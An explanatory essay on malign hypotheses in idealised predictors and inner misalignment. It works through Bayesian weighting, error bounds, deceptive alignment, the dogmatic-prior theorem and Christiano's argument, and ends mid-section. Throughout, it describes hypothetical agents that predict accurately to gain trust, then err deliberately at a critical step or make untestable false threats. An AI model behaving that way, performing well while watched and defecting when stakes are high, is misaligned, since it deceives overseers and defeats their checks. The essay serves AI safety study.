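# Malign hypotheses in world-models and inner misalignment: how rare errors can carry large influence

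## How a predictor weighs its hypotheses

Some systems learn to predict by keeping many candidate explanations of their data and giving the most weight to those that have predicted best so far. AI safety theorists worry that one of these explanations could contain an agent with its own aims, which predicts well as long as that is useful to it.

Suppose a system has correctly predicted a person's last million keystrokes. It now puts most of its weight on the hypothesis that the keystrokes come from a simulated copy of the typist, run by people in another universe who have kept the copy faithful so far. The person is about to type the name of a program, and the system will launch whichever program it predicts. Nobody checks its predictions anymore because it has been so reliable. The people running the simulation then make the copy type the name of a different program that they want launched.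 The system predicts that name, and its only error launches the program they chose.

A *malign hypothesis* contains an agent that predicts well in order to gain weight, then errs on purpose when that serves its aims. In one version, the *simulator hypothesis*, agents in another universe reproduce our observations. A learner that starts with a broad enough list of hypotheses will include malign ones without a programmer adding them. The danger depends on how much weight they carry compared with the plain explanation that a person is typing.

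### Bayes' rule with three hypotheses

In this literature, a *hypothesis* (or world-model) is a program or function that assigns probabilities to what the system will observe next, given its past observations and, in some settings, its actions. Each hypothesis has a weight, which is the system's current probability that the hypothesis is right. After an observation *x*, the system updates the weights using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to *x*, then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to one.

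$$w_{\text{new}}(i)=\frac{w(i)\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j w(j)\,p_j(x)}$$

The weights before any data are the *prior*, and the updated ones are the *posterior*.

Suppose the typist answers a long series of questions with y or n, and the system has three hypotheses. Under Coin, the typist presses y half the time, and under Habit, nine times in ten. Under Copy, somebody else is simulating the typist. They use exactly Habit's probabilities for the first million keystrokes, then reverse them at keystroke 1,000,001, so that y has one chance in ten. The prior weights are 60% for Coin, 30% for Habit and 10% for Copy.

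The first keystroke is y. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior weight by its probability of y gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for Coin, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for Habit and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for Copy. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.66, gives the second column below. The last column assumes that about nine in ten of the million keystrokes are y.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After one y | After nine y and one n | After a million keystrokes |
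|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 60% | 45.5% | 3.6% | practically 0 |
| Habit | 30% | 40.9% | 72.3% | 75% |
| Copy | 10% | 13.6% | 24.1% | 25% |

Coin makes ordinary mistakes, so its weight becomes negligible within a few dozen keystrokes. The ratio of Habit's weight to Copy's stays at three to one throughout the table, because they assign the same probability to every keystroke and each observation multiplies both weights by the same number. Even a million observations provide no evidence about which of the two is right.

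Suppose Habit is the *true hypothesis*, the one whose probabilities match the process that produces the data. The typist will most likely press y at keystroke 1,000,001, and if so, Bayes' rule lowers Copy's weight from 25% to under 4%. But this happens only after the system has made its prediction and perhaps acted on it.

### Following all the hypotheses or only the best one

A *mixture predictor* averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their current weights. At keystroke 1,000,001 it gives y a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A *top-hypothesis predictor* uses only the hypothesis with the highest current weight (the literature calls this MAP, for maximum a posteriori). It ignores Copy and gives y a probability of 0.90. If the priors of Habit and Copy were swapped, the mixture would give y a probability of 0.30 and the top-hypothesis predictor would give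 it 0.10. Under the top-hypothesis rule, a malign hypothesis determines the prediction if it ranks first and has no effect if it ranks second. In a mixture, it influences the prediction in either position, by an amount that depends on its weight.

Poland and Hutter (2005) compared the two rules formally in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*. Write $w_\nu$ for the prior weight of hypothesis $\nu$ and $\nu(x)$ for the probability it assigns to all the data so far. The mixture sums $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ over all hypotheses, while the top-hypothesis rule picks the $\nu$ with the largest product. Both converge to the right probabilities if the true hypothesis is on the list, but the bounds on total error are exponentially worse for the top-hypothesis rule. Poland and Hutter also remarked that much of ordinary machine learning resembles the top-hypothesis rule. Training a neural network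 with a complexity penalty amounts to searching a class of models for the one with the highest weight, and only that model is then used to make predictions.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) starts from a known result about training on many sources at once. Suppose each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen source, and training minimises *log loss*, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. The model with the lowest possible average loss is then exactly the mixture predictor over those sources, with their frequencies as prior weights. Although training a language model selects a single network, that network may itself behave like a mixture as it reads a prompt and narrows down what kind of source the text comes from. In principle, a malign hypothesis could be either the network that training selects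 or one of the explanations that network weighs.

### Description length and the universal prior

In the toy example, the three-to-one ratio between Habit and Copy came from the prior, and no data before the fatal keystroke changed it. So the source of the prior matters a great deal.

A hypothesis with weight *w* has a *description length* of −log₂ *w* bits, so a weight of 1/1024 corresponds to ten bits. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, used this correspondence in the other direction. He gave every binary program of length *L* in some programming language the weight 2^−*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is called the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior. Someone who fed a computer bits chosen by fair coin flips would enter a particular *L*-bit program with the same probability, 2^−*L*.

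A predictor that uses the universal prior predicts the next bit after 0101 by comparing the total weight of all programs whose output begins 01010 with the total for 01011. These programs can differ greatly. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists four that predict what a human types. One simulates the person and their surroundings, one the whole Earth, and one the entire universe from the beginning of time, and each then reads off the typing. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and reads the typing from their simulation. The weight of each program depends only on its length, so a program loses no weight even if it needs more steps than there are atoms in the galaxy.

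A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Xu invented a language, python^10, in which every letter and digit outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write nearly any program in python^10 is to spell out exec with forty letters and then put normal Python in quotation marks. A similar method works between any two general-purpose languages, since a program in one can begin with an interpreter for the other. Description lengths in the two languages therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits, and weights by at most a fixed factor.

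The fixed factor can be enormous. A language can have a one-symbol command that runs Copy, which makes Copy about as short as a program can be. In *Solomonoff Induction*, a philosopher's survey, Sterkenburg (2026) points out that the ratio between the probabilities two such priors assign to any particular sequence can be anything at all, depending on the languages chosen. If the data come from a computable random process, predictors built on different languages eventually approach the same probabilities, but this may take a very long time. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) tries to make the choice less arbitrary by tying the language to the information a learner can already consult. Another predictor can then beat the resulting universal predictor only to the extent that it contains extra information about the data in advance. This narrows the choice of language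 for a learner in a known position, but doesn't settle how to describe that position.

The universal prior is also uncomputable. Some programs run forever without printing anything further, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so no procedure can finish the sums. A cleverer definition would not fix this, because no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. Given any computable predictor, a computer can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step, then writing down a bit to which it gave no more than one half. The resulting sequence is a computable pattern that the predictor never learns.

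Theorists still use the universal prior. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" that real methods could approximate, and people find this plausible because of the guarantee on its total error. Sterkenburg is unconvinced because, with a suitable choice of language and limits on running time, every computable method approximates some version of the ideal. Every such approximation also loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, which was the point of the ideal. Advising engineers to "approximate Solomonoff" therefore gives them almost no guidance.

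The objection has less force against safety theorists, who use the ideal to study what can go wrong in a learner that favours simple explanations and has more than enough computing power to consider strange ones. The universal prior lets them state that question exactly. In a review attached to Xu's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that framing the problem in terms of the universal prior makes it look like a quirk of one odd formalism, when a sufficiently powerful learner with a bias towards simplicity could have the same problem without using that prior.

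Li and Teng give a more concrete reason for caution about applying results for the ideal mixture to trained models. A trained model can predict almost as well as the ideal mixture on average and still do badly on a rare source, because the extra error there can grow in proportion to one over the source's prior weight. Their construction changes a predictor only after an opening that almost never occurs in training, where it ruins a long run of predictions but barely raises the average loss. The construction involves no agent, so it shows a limit on what good average scores can establish but is not evidence that malign hypotheses exist.

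### Mistakes, bad generalisation and chosen errors

Most of the vocabulary for the matching worry about trained models comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). An *optimizer* is a system that searches through outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by its designer. A *learned optimizer* (the paper's term is mesa-optimizer) is a trained model that carries out such a search. The term refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent that has emerged inside it. *Inner misalignment* is a mismatch between the aim the training process selects for and the aim the selected model pursues. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, though some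 humans decide not to have children.

Wrong predictions come in several kinds that are easy to confuse. A hypothesis that is simply mistaken, such as Coin, makes errors on ordinary data and loses weight for them.

A hypothesis may also fit all the past data but generalise badly. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and training cannot distinguish between the two. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it may head competently for the red objects. That agent could well be a learned optimizer with inner misalignment, but its error comes when the surroundings change, and nothing in it selects when to fail. A few training mazes with blue doors would have exposed the error.

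The agent inside a malign hypothesis chooses when to make an error. It has a reason to predict correctly whenever it recognises a test, and to save its error for a decision worth influencing. More training data of the usual kind then gives it more opportunities to be right. The closest counterpart among trained models is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimizer pursues the training objective as a means to some other end.

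In the toy example, Copy's chosen error adds to its description length, because Copy needs an extra instruction about keystroke 1,000,001 and Habit does not. Xu argues that the programs at issue contain no such instruction. They specify the laws of a universe in which agents arise, and the agents work out for themselves that predicting well first and cheating later serves their goals. The plan adds nothing to the program's length because it results from running the program. Much of the dispute depends on whether a description of a whole universe with agents in it can be shorter than a direct description of the typist.

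### Where the argument comes from

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, that agents in simple universes might control much of the universal prior. Xu's 2020 exposition made the argument more widely known and collected the objections. Michael Cohen criticised Christiano's post in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. In the comments there, Christiano conceded that his post had been "pretty unclear" and retold the argument as a story about a civilisation that discovers how simple its own physics is. Nearly all of this discussion has taken place in forum posts and comment threads. An index page by abramdemski, *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists ten posts, the oldest from 2018, which reach no consensus. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*,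 wrote that the argument had never made sense to him. Wyeth (2025), formerly a sceptic, came to think in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that it has no obvious logical flaw, but still guessed that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

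## Why a hypothesis that is rarely wrong can do great harm

Confidence in mixture predictors rests on a short proof about their total error. If the mixture includes the true hypothesis with prior weight *w*, its total error can exceed the true hypothesis's by at most a fixed amount, no matter how long it runs. This holds even if malign hypotheses carry most of the remaining weight. But the proof limits only the amount of error, and the harm also depends on when the errors occur.

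### The limit on total error

A mixture's probability for a whole sequence of observations *x* is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true hypothesis alone:

$$M(x)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)\;\ge\; w\,p_{\text{true}}(x)$$

Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns this into a statement about log loss:

$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 p_{\text{true}}(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

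The probability a predictor gives the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each observation in turn, so its logarithm is a sum. The left-hand side is therefore the mixture's total log loss over all its predictions, and the first term on the right is the same total for the true hypothesis. The mixture's total can exceed the true hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits. Leike's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, derives a series of error bounds from this inequality. Under the universal prior, log₂(1/*w*) is the length of the true program, so if that program is 1,000 bits long, the mixture's extra loss is at most 1,000 bits.

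Bayes' rule also gives the exact extra loss up to any point. The current weight of the true hypothesis is *w* · p_true(*x*) / M(*x*), so the extra loss so far equals log₂ of the factor by which that weight has grown. Each bit of extra loss doubles the weight, which cannot exceed one, so the total extra loss is limited.

In the version of the typist example where Copy starts with 30% and Habit, the true hypothesis, with 10%, the mixture can lose at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, relative to Habit. It loses 1.3 bits while the early keystrokes eliminate Coin and raise Habit's weight from 10% to 25%. For the rest of the first million keystrokes, Habit and Copy agree and the mixture loses nothing. Then the typist presses y at keystroke 1,000,001. The mixture had assigned y a probability of 0.30 and Habit had assigned it 0.90, so the mixture loses another 1.6 bits and Habit's weight rises to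 75%. Only 0.4 bits remain for all later predictions. The log loss from the one fatal prediction is about the same as the loss from the harmless uncertainty of the first few dozen keystrokes.

### Counting mistakes

The same argument limits the number of mistakes. Suppose every hypothesis is deterministic, so it predicts one symbol at each step and a single mistake eliminates it. The predictor follows the weighted majority. Whenever it is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the surviving weight were also wrong, and they are eliminated. After *k* mistakes, at most 2^−*k* of the original weight survives. The true hypothesis never makes a mistake, so at least *w* always survives. Hence 2^−*k* ≥ *w*, so *k* is at most log₂(1/*w*).

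If the data are partly random, even the true hypothesis makes mistakes, and the bound limits how many more the mixture makes. Under a bound that Leike takes from Marcus Hutter, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most 2*L* + 2√(2*LE*), where *L* is the natural logarithm of 1/*w* and *E* is the expected number of mistakes by the true hypothesis. If someone types y nine times in ten, even a perfect predictor will make about 100,000 mistakes in a million keystrokes. With a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ for the true hypothesis, the bound then allows about 3,400 extra mistakes.

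This limit is far too pessimistic for the typist. The square-root term matters only when the true probabilities are close to one half, where predicting y is about as good as predicting n. Leike proves that if these probabilities always differ from one half by at least *d*, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most *L*/*d*. For the typist, *d* is 0.4, so the limit falls to about 35.

### When the mistakes come

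When the hypotheses are deterministic and *w* is 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), a majority predictor makes at most 20 mistakes in a million predictions, so it is right at least 99.998% of the time. The limit is still 20 over a billion predictions.

The 20 mistakes could all come at the start or at steps 700,000 to 700,019, because the proof uses only how much weight each mistake removes, not when it happens. If all the surviving hypotheses agreed on half a million correct predictions, those predictions don't reduce the number of mistakes still possible. That number falls only when the true hypothesis gains weight relative to its rivals, which happens only when some rival is wrong. Until the true hypothesis has more than half of the surviving weight, the majority can be wrong at the next step even after a perfect record. After that, the majority can never be wrong again.

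Leike describes the universal predictor's convergence on a computable sequence as both fast and slow. The predictor's total number of mistakes is at most a small multiple of the true program's length, but the probability it assigns to a surprise shrinks more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero. This is because a program that copies the true one up to step *t* and then does something else needs only enough extra bits to specify *t*, and some enormous numbers, such as a trillion, have very short descriptions. So the predictor always keeps noticeable weight on a change at some easily described moment in the far future.

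*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* uses similar reasoning to argue that one kind of malign hypothesis loses influence over time. Suppose a simulator hypothesis predicts that an intervention may come after any pivotal moment, without specifying which one. Its weight then falls each time a pivotal moment passes normally. If pivotal moments are the ones with short descriptions, they must also become rarer, because the number of short descriptions is limited. The predictor should therefore eventually learn that nobody will intervene. But Wyeth admits that the possibility of an intervention could influence the predictor for many years first. If the hypothesis assigns a 1% chance of intervention to each moment, then after a hundred uneventful ones it still has 37% of the weight it would have had if it had ruled out intervention.

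### When one step matters more than the rest

So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that a mistake on any of 999,999 of the million predictions does 1 unit of harm, while a mistake on the one remaining, critical prediction does a billion units. The predictor makes 20 mistakes.

| Where the mistakes fall | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| All on ordinary predictions | 99.998% | 20 |
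| At random | 99.998% | about 20,000 on average |
| One on the critical prediction | 99.998% | 1,000,000,019 |

The predictor's accuracy is the same in every row. A different predictor that made 1,000 mistakes, all on ordinary steps, would have fifty times the error rate but do about a millionth of the harm shown in the last row.

The middle row shows the harm to expect if mistakes are unrelated to the stakes. Average accuracy is then a reasonable guide to harm, because halving the number of mistakes halves the expected harm. Ordinary mistakes may be somewhat more likely when the stakes are high, since high-stakes situations are often unusual and a predictor has had little practice with them. But an agent inside a malign hypothesis deliberately looks for the critical step. By choosing when to err, it does about 50,000 times the harm expected from random timing, and it needs only one of the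 20 mistakes to do so.

The bound can be extended to account for how much harm each mistake does, but it would still allow the most harmful mistake. Leike notes that many results about mistakes also hold for other measures of loss, provided that the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the harm of every mistake by a billion meets this condition, but after multiplying back, a limit of 20 units of loss becomes a limit of 20 billion on total harm. More precisely, the worst possible total is the sum of the 20 largest harms, shown in the last row of the table.

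### Controlling a single prediction

Suppose the predictor has only two deterministic hypotheses left, a malign one with weight 0.9 and the true one with weight 0.1. They agree on everything until the critical step, where the malign hypothesis predicts n and the true one predicts y. The mixture therefore gives n a probability of 0.9. The typist presses y, so the malign hypothesis's weight drops to zero and the true hypothesis has all the weight from then on. The mixture lost log₂ 10 bits at this step, the most the bound still allowed.

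A malign hypothesis thus loses all its weight in exchange for control of one prediction, which the agent inside it may find worthwhile. Losing that weight corrects later predictions only if the predictor is still running after the critical step and still receives accurate observations. If the predicted name launched a program that takes over the machine, both conditions may fail.

How much weight a malign hypothesis needs to cause harm depends on how the system turns probabilities into actions. At a weight of 0.4, it would have no effect on a system that always follows the majority, but a system that samples its actions from the predicted probabilities would still launch the wrong program with probability 0.4. A system that acts only when it is at least 99% confident requires the malign hypothesis to outweigh the true one by 99 to 1. The ratio between the two doesn't change while they predict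 equally well, so a hypothesis with a large enough advantage in the prior meets this threshold from the start.

Several malign hypotheses can cause mistakes at different steps. If together they have 1,023 times the weight of the true hypothesis, and about half of the surviving weight agrees on one false prediction at each critical step, they can cause ten mistakes before the true hypothesis catches up. The number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the weight ratio, because each mistake requires about half of the remaining weight.

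A malign hypothesis that predicts probabilities can spread its errors over many steps. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a system that learns to imitate a human demonstrator, pointed out that treachery can take the form of small shifts in probability. Suppose the true chance of y is 0.9. A hypothesis that reverses this to 0.1 for one step loses 2.5 bits on average against the true one, so its relative weight falls to about a sixth. If it assigns 0.8 instead, it loses only 0.05 bits on average, so it could do this at nearly 50 steps for the same total loss as one reversal. Each small shift gives the agent much less influence, so this approach suits situations in which many decisions each matter a little.

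### Why following only the top hypothesis is worse

A top-hypothesis predictor has a much weaker guarantee. Each mistake eliminates the hypothesis it was following, which may have had only a tiny share of the total weight. The next-ranked hypothesis takes over and can be wrong immediately. Since the weights add up to at most one, at most 1/*w* hypotheses can have a weight of *w* or more, and the predictor may have to go through all the others before it reaches the true one. With *w* equal to 2⁻²⁰, the limit is 1,048,575 mistakes instead of 20, and a million predictions could all be wrong. This is the simplest case of Poland and Hutter's result that the bounds for this rule are exponentially worse.

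Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses with nearly equal weights, of which 999 are malign and the lightest one is true. Each malign hypothesis makes a single false prediction, when it reaches the top of the ranking. The top-hypothesis predictor follows each of them in turn and makes 999 mistakes. A mixture of the same hypotheses makes only one, because the others outvote each malign hypothesis when it is wrong, until only the last malign hypothesis and the slightly lighter true one remain.

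To control a mixture, then, malign hypotheses have to make the same false prediction at the same time. This may be difficult for agents with different aims. According to an argument in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, they would need different false predictions to get different results. Under the top-hypothesis rule, malign hypotheses don't need to agree.

In the same comments, people disagreed at length about how often the worst case would arise. A critic of the post estimated that the prior weight *w* of a correct model of a person is probably below 2 to the power of minus 10¹⁴, or one divided by a number with some thirty trillion digits. A limit that grows with 1/*w* would be useless at that scale, while log₂(1/*w*) would be a hundred trillion.

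The post's author agreed about the mathematics but called the worst case "pretty preposterous" in practice, because it requires wrong hypotheses to fail one at a time. If the first observation is a paragraph of English text, at least half of the hypotheses that outrank the true one will have predicted some other text, and that observation eliminates them. As long as observations keep eliminating hypotheses at this rate, the number of mistakes stays logarithmic even for the top-hypothesis rule. This phase ends, if at all, when every hypothesis still ahead of the true one can predict correctly and fails only on purpose. After that, the number of mistakes depends on the *malign ratio*, the weight of malign hypotheses divided by the weight of the true one, rather than on the true hypothesis's tiny prior weight alone.

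The critic accepted this but doubted that the ratio is small. If models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the true one needed 100 bits more than a malign one, which would make the ratio about 2¹⁰⁰. The author replied that a single malign hypothesis causes one mistake even if it has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the true one, so what matters is how many separate hypotheses are ahead of the true one. The critic answered that there would be about 2¹⁰⁰ of those too, because the malign program can be padded with up to 100 spare bits and still be no longer than the true one.

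The critic's last step needs the assumption that the extra bits change when or how the agent inside each program acts. Programs that differ only in meaningless padding make identical predictions, so they all fail at the same step and one observation removes them together. The critic said that the bits might be useful ones, and a few dozen bits are enough to specify different moments. The author still expected a good share of the malign hypotheses to choose the same few moments, because some decisions matter much more than others. The critic thought that a competent agent would avoid a moment at which it was likely to be caught. They did not settle this disagreement, which affects any method that needs more resources as the malign ratio grows, including methods that ask a human for help.

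### What the error bounds exclude

In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, two people argued about whether error bounds rule out well-timed mistakes. One defended a version of the universal predictor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and that keeps the usual guarantee relative to any of those programs. The other asked how anyone could know that the programs it finds have no goals of their own. The defender pointed to the prediction error bounds.

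The sceptic replied that such bounds are asymptotic or hold only on average, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how they exclude learned optimizers in the prior. The defender objected that the bound covers the total expected loss, summed over all the data. The sceptic already knew this and was not persuaded, because a learned optimizer also predicts extremely well over all the data. Its total loss therefore stays far below the bound, and it can choose its false predictions carefully to survive for a long time.

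The sceptic's conclusion holds even though the defender was right that the bound applies to every finite stretch of data, not only in the limit. In the two-hypothesis example, the total extra loss was 3.3 bits and stayed within the bound at every step, yet the system still launched the wrong program. The bound can exclude even one wrong majority prediction only if the remaining allowance is less than one bit, which requires the true hypothesis to have more than half the weight already. Someone who knew that it did would have no reason to worry about malign hypotheses.

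The defender also pointed out that the bound assumes a program can only output predictions, whereas a real program might try to interfere with the hardware it runs on. The sceptic briefly mentioned that a hypothesis with goals could make false predictions about options that nobody is likely to choose. No error bound covers these predictions, because nobody observes what would have happened.

### False predictions about actions not taken

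A pure predictor sees the outcome of everything it predicts. An agent that chooses between actions also has to predict the outcomes of actions it doesn't take, and it never finds out whether those predictions were right.

Suppose a purchasing system orders from supplier A or supplier B every week and receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on the results. It has always used A, which yields 0.3. The system has two hypotheses, which agree about A. The true one, with 30% of the weight, predicts that B would yield 0.8. The false one, with 70%, predicts that a single order from B would ruin the company and reduce all future rewards to zero. The expected reward from switching is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, less than the 0.3 from A, so the system orders from A again. Both hypotheses predict the result correctly and keep their weights, so the system makes the same calculation every week and never switches.

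Any weight above 62.5% on the threatening hypothesis is enough for this, because the true hypothesis then has too little weight for the possible 0.8 to justify the risk. At 60%, the system would expect 0.32 from switching and would order from B. The first normal delivery would then eliminate the threatening hypothesis.

Unlike Copy, which lost weight after influencing one prediction, a hypothesis that makes a successful false threat loses no weight, because the agent avoids the action that would expose the threat as false. A false promise is less durable, since it tempts the agent to take the action and discover the truth. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, its author drew the same contrast. He assumed that each treacherous model errs once in pure imitation, and noted that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act for reward, a model could err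 repeatedly about actions that the system does not take.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) formalised this trap as a theorem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The theorem concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI uses a universal prior over computable environments, updates it with Bayes' rule, and takes whichever action has the highest expected future reward. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. Its *value* is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1.

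The theorem applies to any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ (one that gives positive weight to every environment in the class) and any number ε greater than zero. For any such choice, there is another universal mixture, ξ′, under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and ξ gives a value above ε to continuing with π. Leike and Hutter assume rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many possible actions and observations, and discount weights that add up to a finite total over all future rewards. They call the prior behind ξ′ the *dogmatic prior* because an agent that uses it will stick to π, whatever ideology π represents, since it expects deviating to turn out badly.

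The proof builds an environment ν that produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ does while the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture ξ′ combines ν and ξ with weights in the ratio 1 to ε. Because ξ′ contains ξ, it still gives positive weight to every environment, so it counts as universal.

Suppose the agent has followed π for some time. Both parts of the mixture gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so the weights of ν and ξ are still in the ratio 1 to ε. If the agent departs from π, its expected value is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, which averages to at most ε/(1 + ε), less than ε. If it continues with π, the value is above ε under both parts, so continuing is strictly better. For ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure leads to hell, and it will stay with a policy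 worth 0.02 even if some other action would in fact bring the maximum reward for the rest of time.

The agent cannot change this by collecting more of the same kind of data. Leike and Hutter stress that AIXI does learn to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but it generally does not learn the value of actions it never takes. It can therefore have a perfect prediction record and still be wrong about every alternative.

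Leike also calculated how far the dogmatic prior is from an ordinary one. On the machine that defines the dogmatic prior, an ordinary program needs at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is seven bits for ε = 0.01. In pure prediction, making the true program seven bits longer would lead to at most seven more mistakes, but under the dogmatic prior those seven bits can fix an agent's behaviour permanently. A change of programming language is therefore relatively harmless for prediction, while Leike and Hutter conclude that no comparable reassurance is possible for AIXI.

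According to the thesis, a dogmatic prior can make an agent that chooses between slot machines get stuck on any machine that pays something on average. It can also make an agent that moves between a finite number of states get stuck in any loop with a positive reward. If an agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, the prior can keep it on a policy that gets only one bit in three right, even though random guessing would get about half right.

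The theorem is limited evidence about malign hypotheses, because the environment ν contains no agent and Leike and Hutter chose the prior to make AIXI fail. An ordinary universal prior also contains ν, but ν must include a description of the policy π, which lowers its weight. Such a prior also contains a mirror image of ν in which the first departure from π leads to maximum reward forever, and the theorem doesn't establish which of the two has more weight. To show that the same danger arises with an ordinary prior, one would need a reason why threats in favour of one particular policy should have a lot of weight. The argument that simple programs contain agents who steer predictions is meant to supply one. The theorem does show that good predictions don't protect against such threats if they have that much weight.

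The dogmatic prior may also fail to keep the agent following π if the value of doing so falls below ε, because the agent then has little to lose by trying something else. To keep the agent following π, the prior also has to include environments with irreversible disasters. Leike cites Hutter's result that a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally, whatever its prior weights, if it considers only environments in which every state stays reachable from every other and looks further and further ahead as time passes. This result depends on the agent's designer ruling out permanent ruin in advance.

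### What exploration would cost

The obvious remedy is to make the agent depart from π now and then. A single departure refutes ν if anything other than hell follows. *Thompson sampling*, an old method for choosing under uncertainty, would provide such departures. At intervals, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. With ε = 0.01, it would pick a hypothesis from the ordinary part of the mixture about once in a hundred draws, and would often depart from π soon after.

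Brief experiments are not always enough, because a hypothesis can place the consequences of a departure further in the future. Leike describes a family of environments in which a path to a better region opens at some unknown time. To check whether it has opened, the agent has to give up some reward and walk the whole path. A closed path may still open later, so the agent has to keep checking. In general, an agent must explore infinitely often to approach optimal behaviour in every environment of this kind. Each exploration must last for the agent's whole effective horizon, the stretch of future steps that contains nearly all the reward it cares about.

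Some departures are irreversible, however. Suppose an agent could be in either of two environments. In one, taking action *a* first leads to zero reward forever and taking action *b* first leads to maximum reward forever. In the other, it is the reverse. Whichever action the agent takes first, it gets zero reward forever in one of the two environments, and it has no data beforehand to tell them apart. Similarly, an agent that has always followed π cannot tell a true warning about a trap from a false one, since both fit everything it has seen.

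An agent that explores enough to be optimal in the long run has to enter every trap, in case there is something valuable inside. Once it is caught, all its actions are equally bad, so each is technically optimal and the agent meets the formal criterion. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes this its central result and concludes that all such agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI avoids this when it judges that further exploration is not worth the risk, but then it may stop exploring for good. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries an uncertain action at step 100 and gets no reward. It then considers success so unlikely that it never again gives up other reward to try that action.

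Exploration does little lasting harm when mistakes are reversible. Leike proves that if the environment allows the agent to recover from its errors, and the agent's discounting meets some mild conditions, the average reward that Thompson sampling loses per step goes to zero. A trial order from supplier B would normally be reversible, but launching an unknown program to see whether it takes over the machine would not be.

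## The argument that simple programs contain agents who steer predictions

Leike and Hutter had to choose their dogmatic prior so that it would make AIXI fail. Christiano argues that an ordinary universal prior may go wrong without anyone's help, because it includes short programs in which agents work out how to influence a prediction. His argument has five premises:

1. Some very short programs compute whole universes in which intelligent agents eventually arise.
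2. Some of these agents discover that their universe has a short program, and conclude that their behaviour affects the universal prior.
3. Some of them want to influence the decisions that other people make with that prior.
4. They can find and control an *output channel*, the rule by which a program picks out, from the universe it computes, the bits that count as its prediction.
5. They fill the channel with accurate predictions at first, then insert a false one at a decision they care about.

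The word "some" makes these premises easier to satisfy. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that the argument needs only one suitable universe, even if most agents are uninterested. If one simple universe in a thousand contains agents who try this, a program needs only about ten extra bits to pick out such a universe, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Even if most civilisations wouldn't bother, the program therefore needs only a few more bits, but a proof that none could succeed would refute the argument.

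Cohen accepted this arithmetic but warned against dismissing ten bits. Ten bits is small compared with the full description of a world like ours, but the relative weight of two hypotheses depends on the difference between their lengths, and several small reductions in length could add up to more than that difference.

### How short a universe with agents could be

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each tick, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have expressed these rules in 96, 39, 32 and even 6 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square, at one bit per cell, and 2 bytes for an output channel, such as one cell read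 at very long intervals. With the 6-byte rules, the total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

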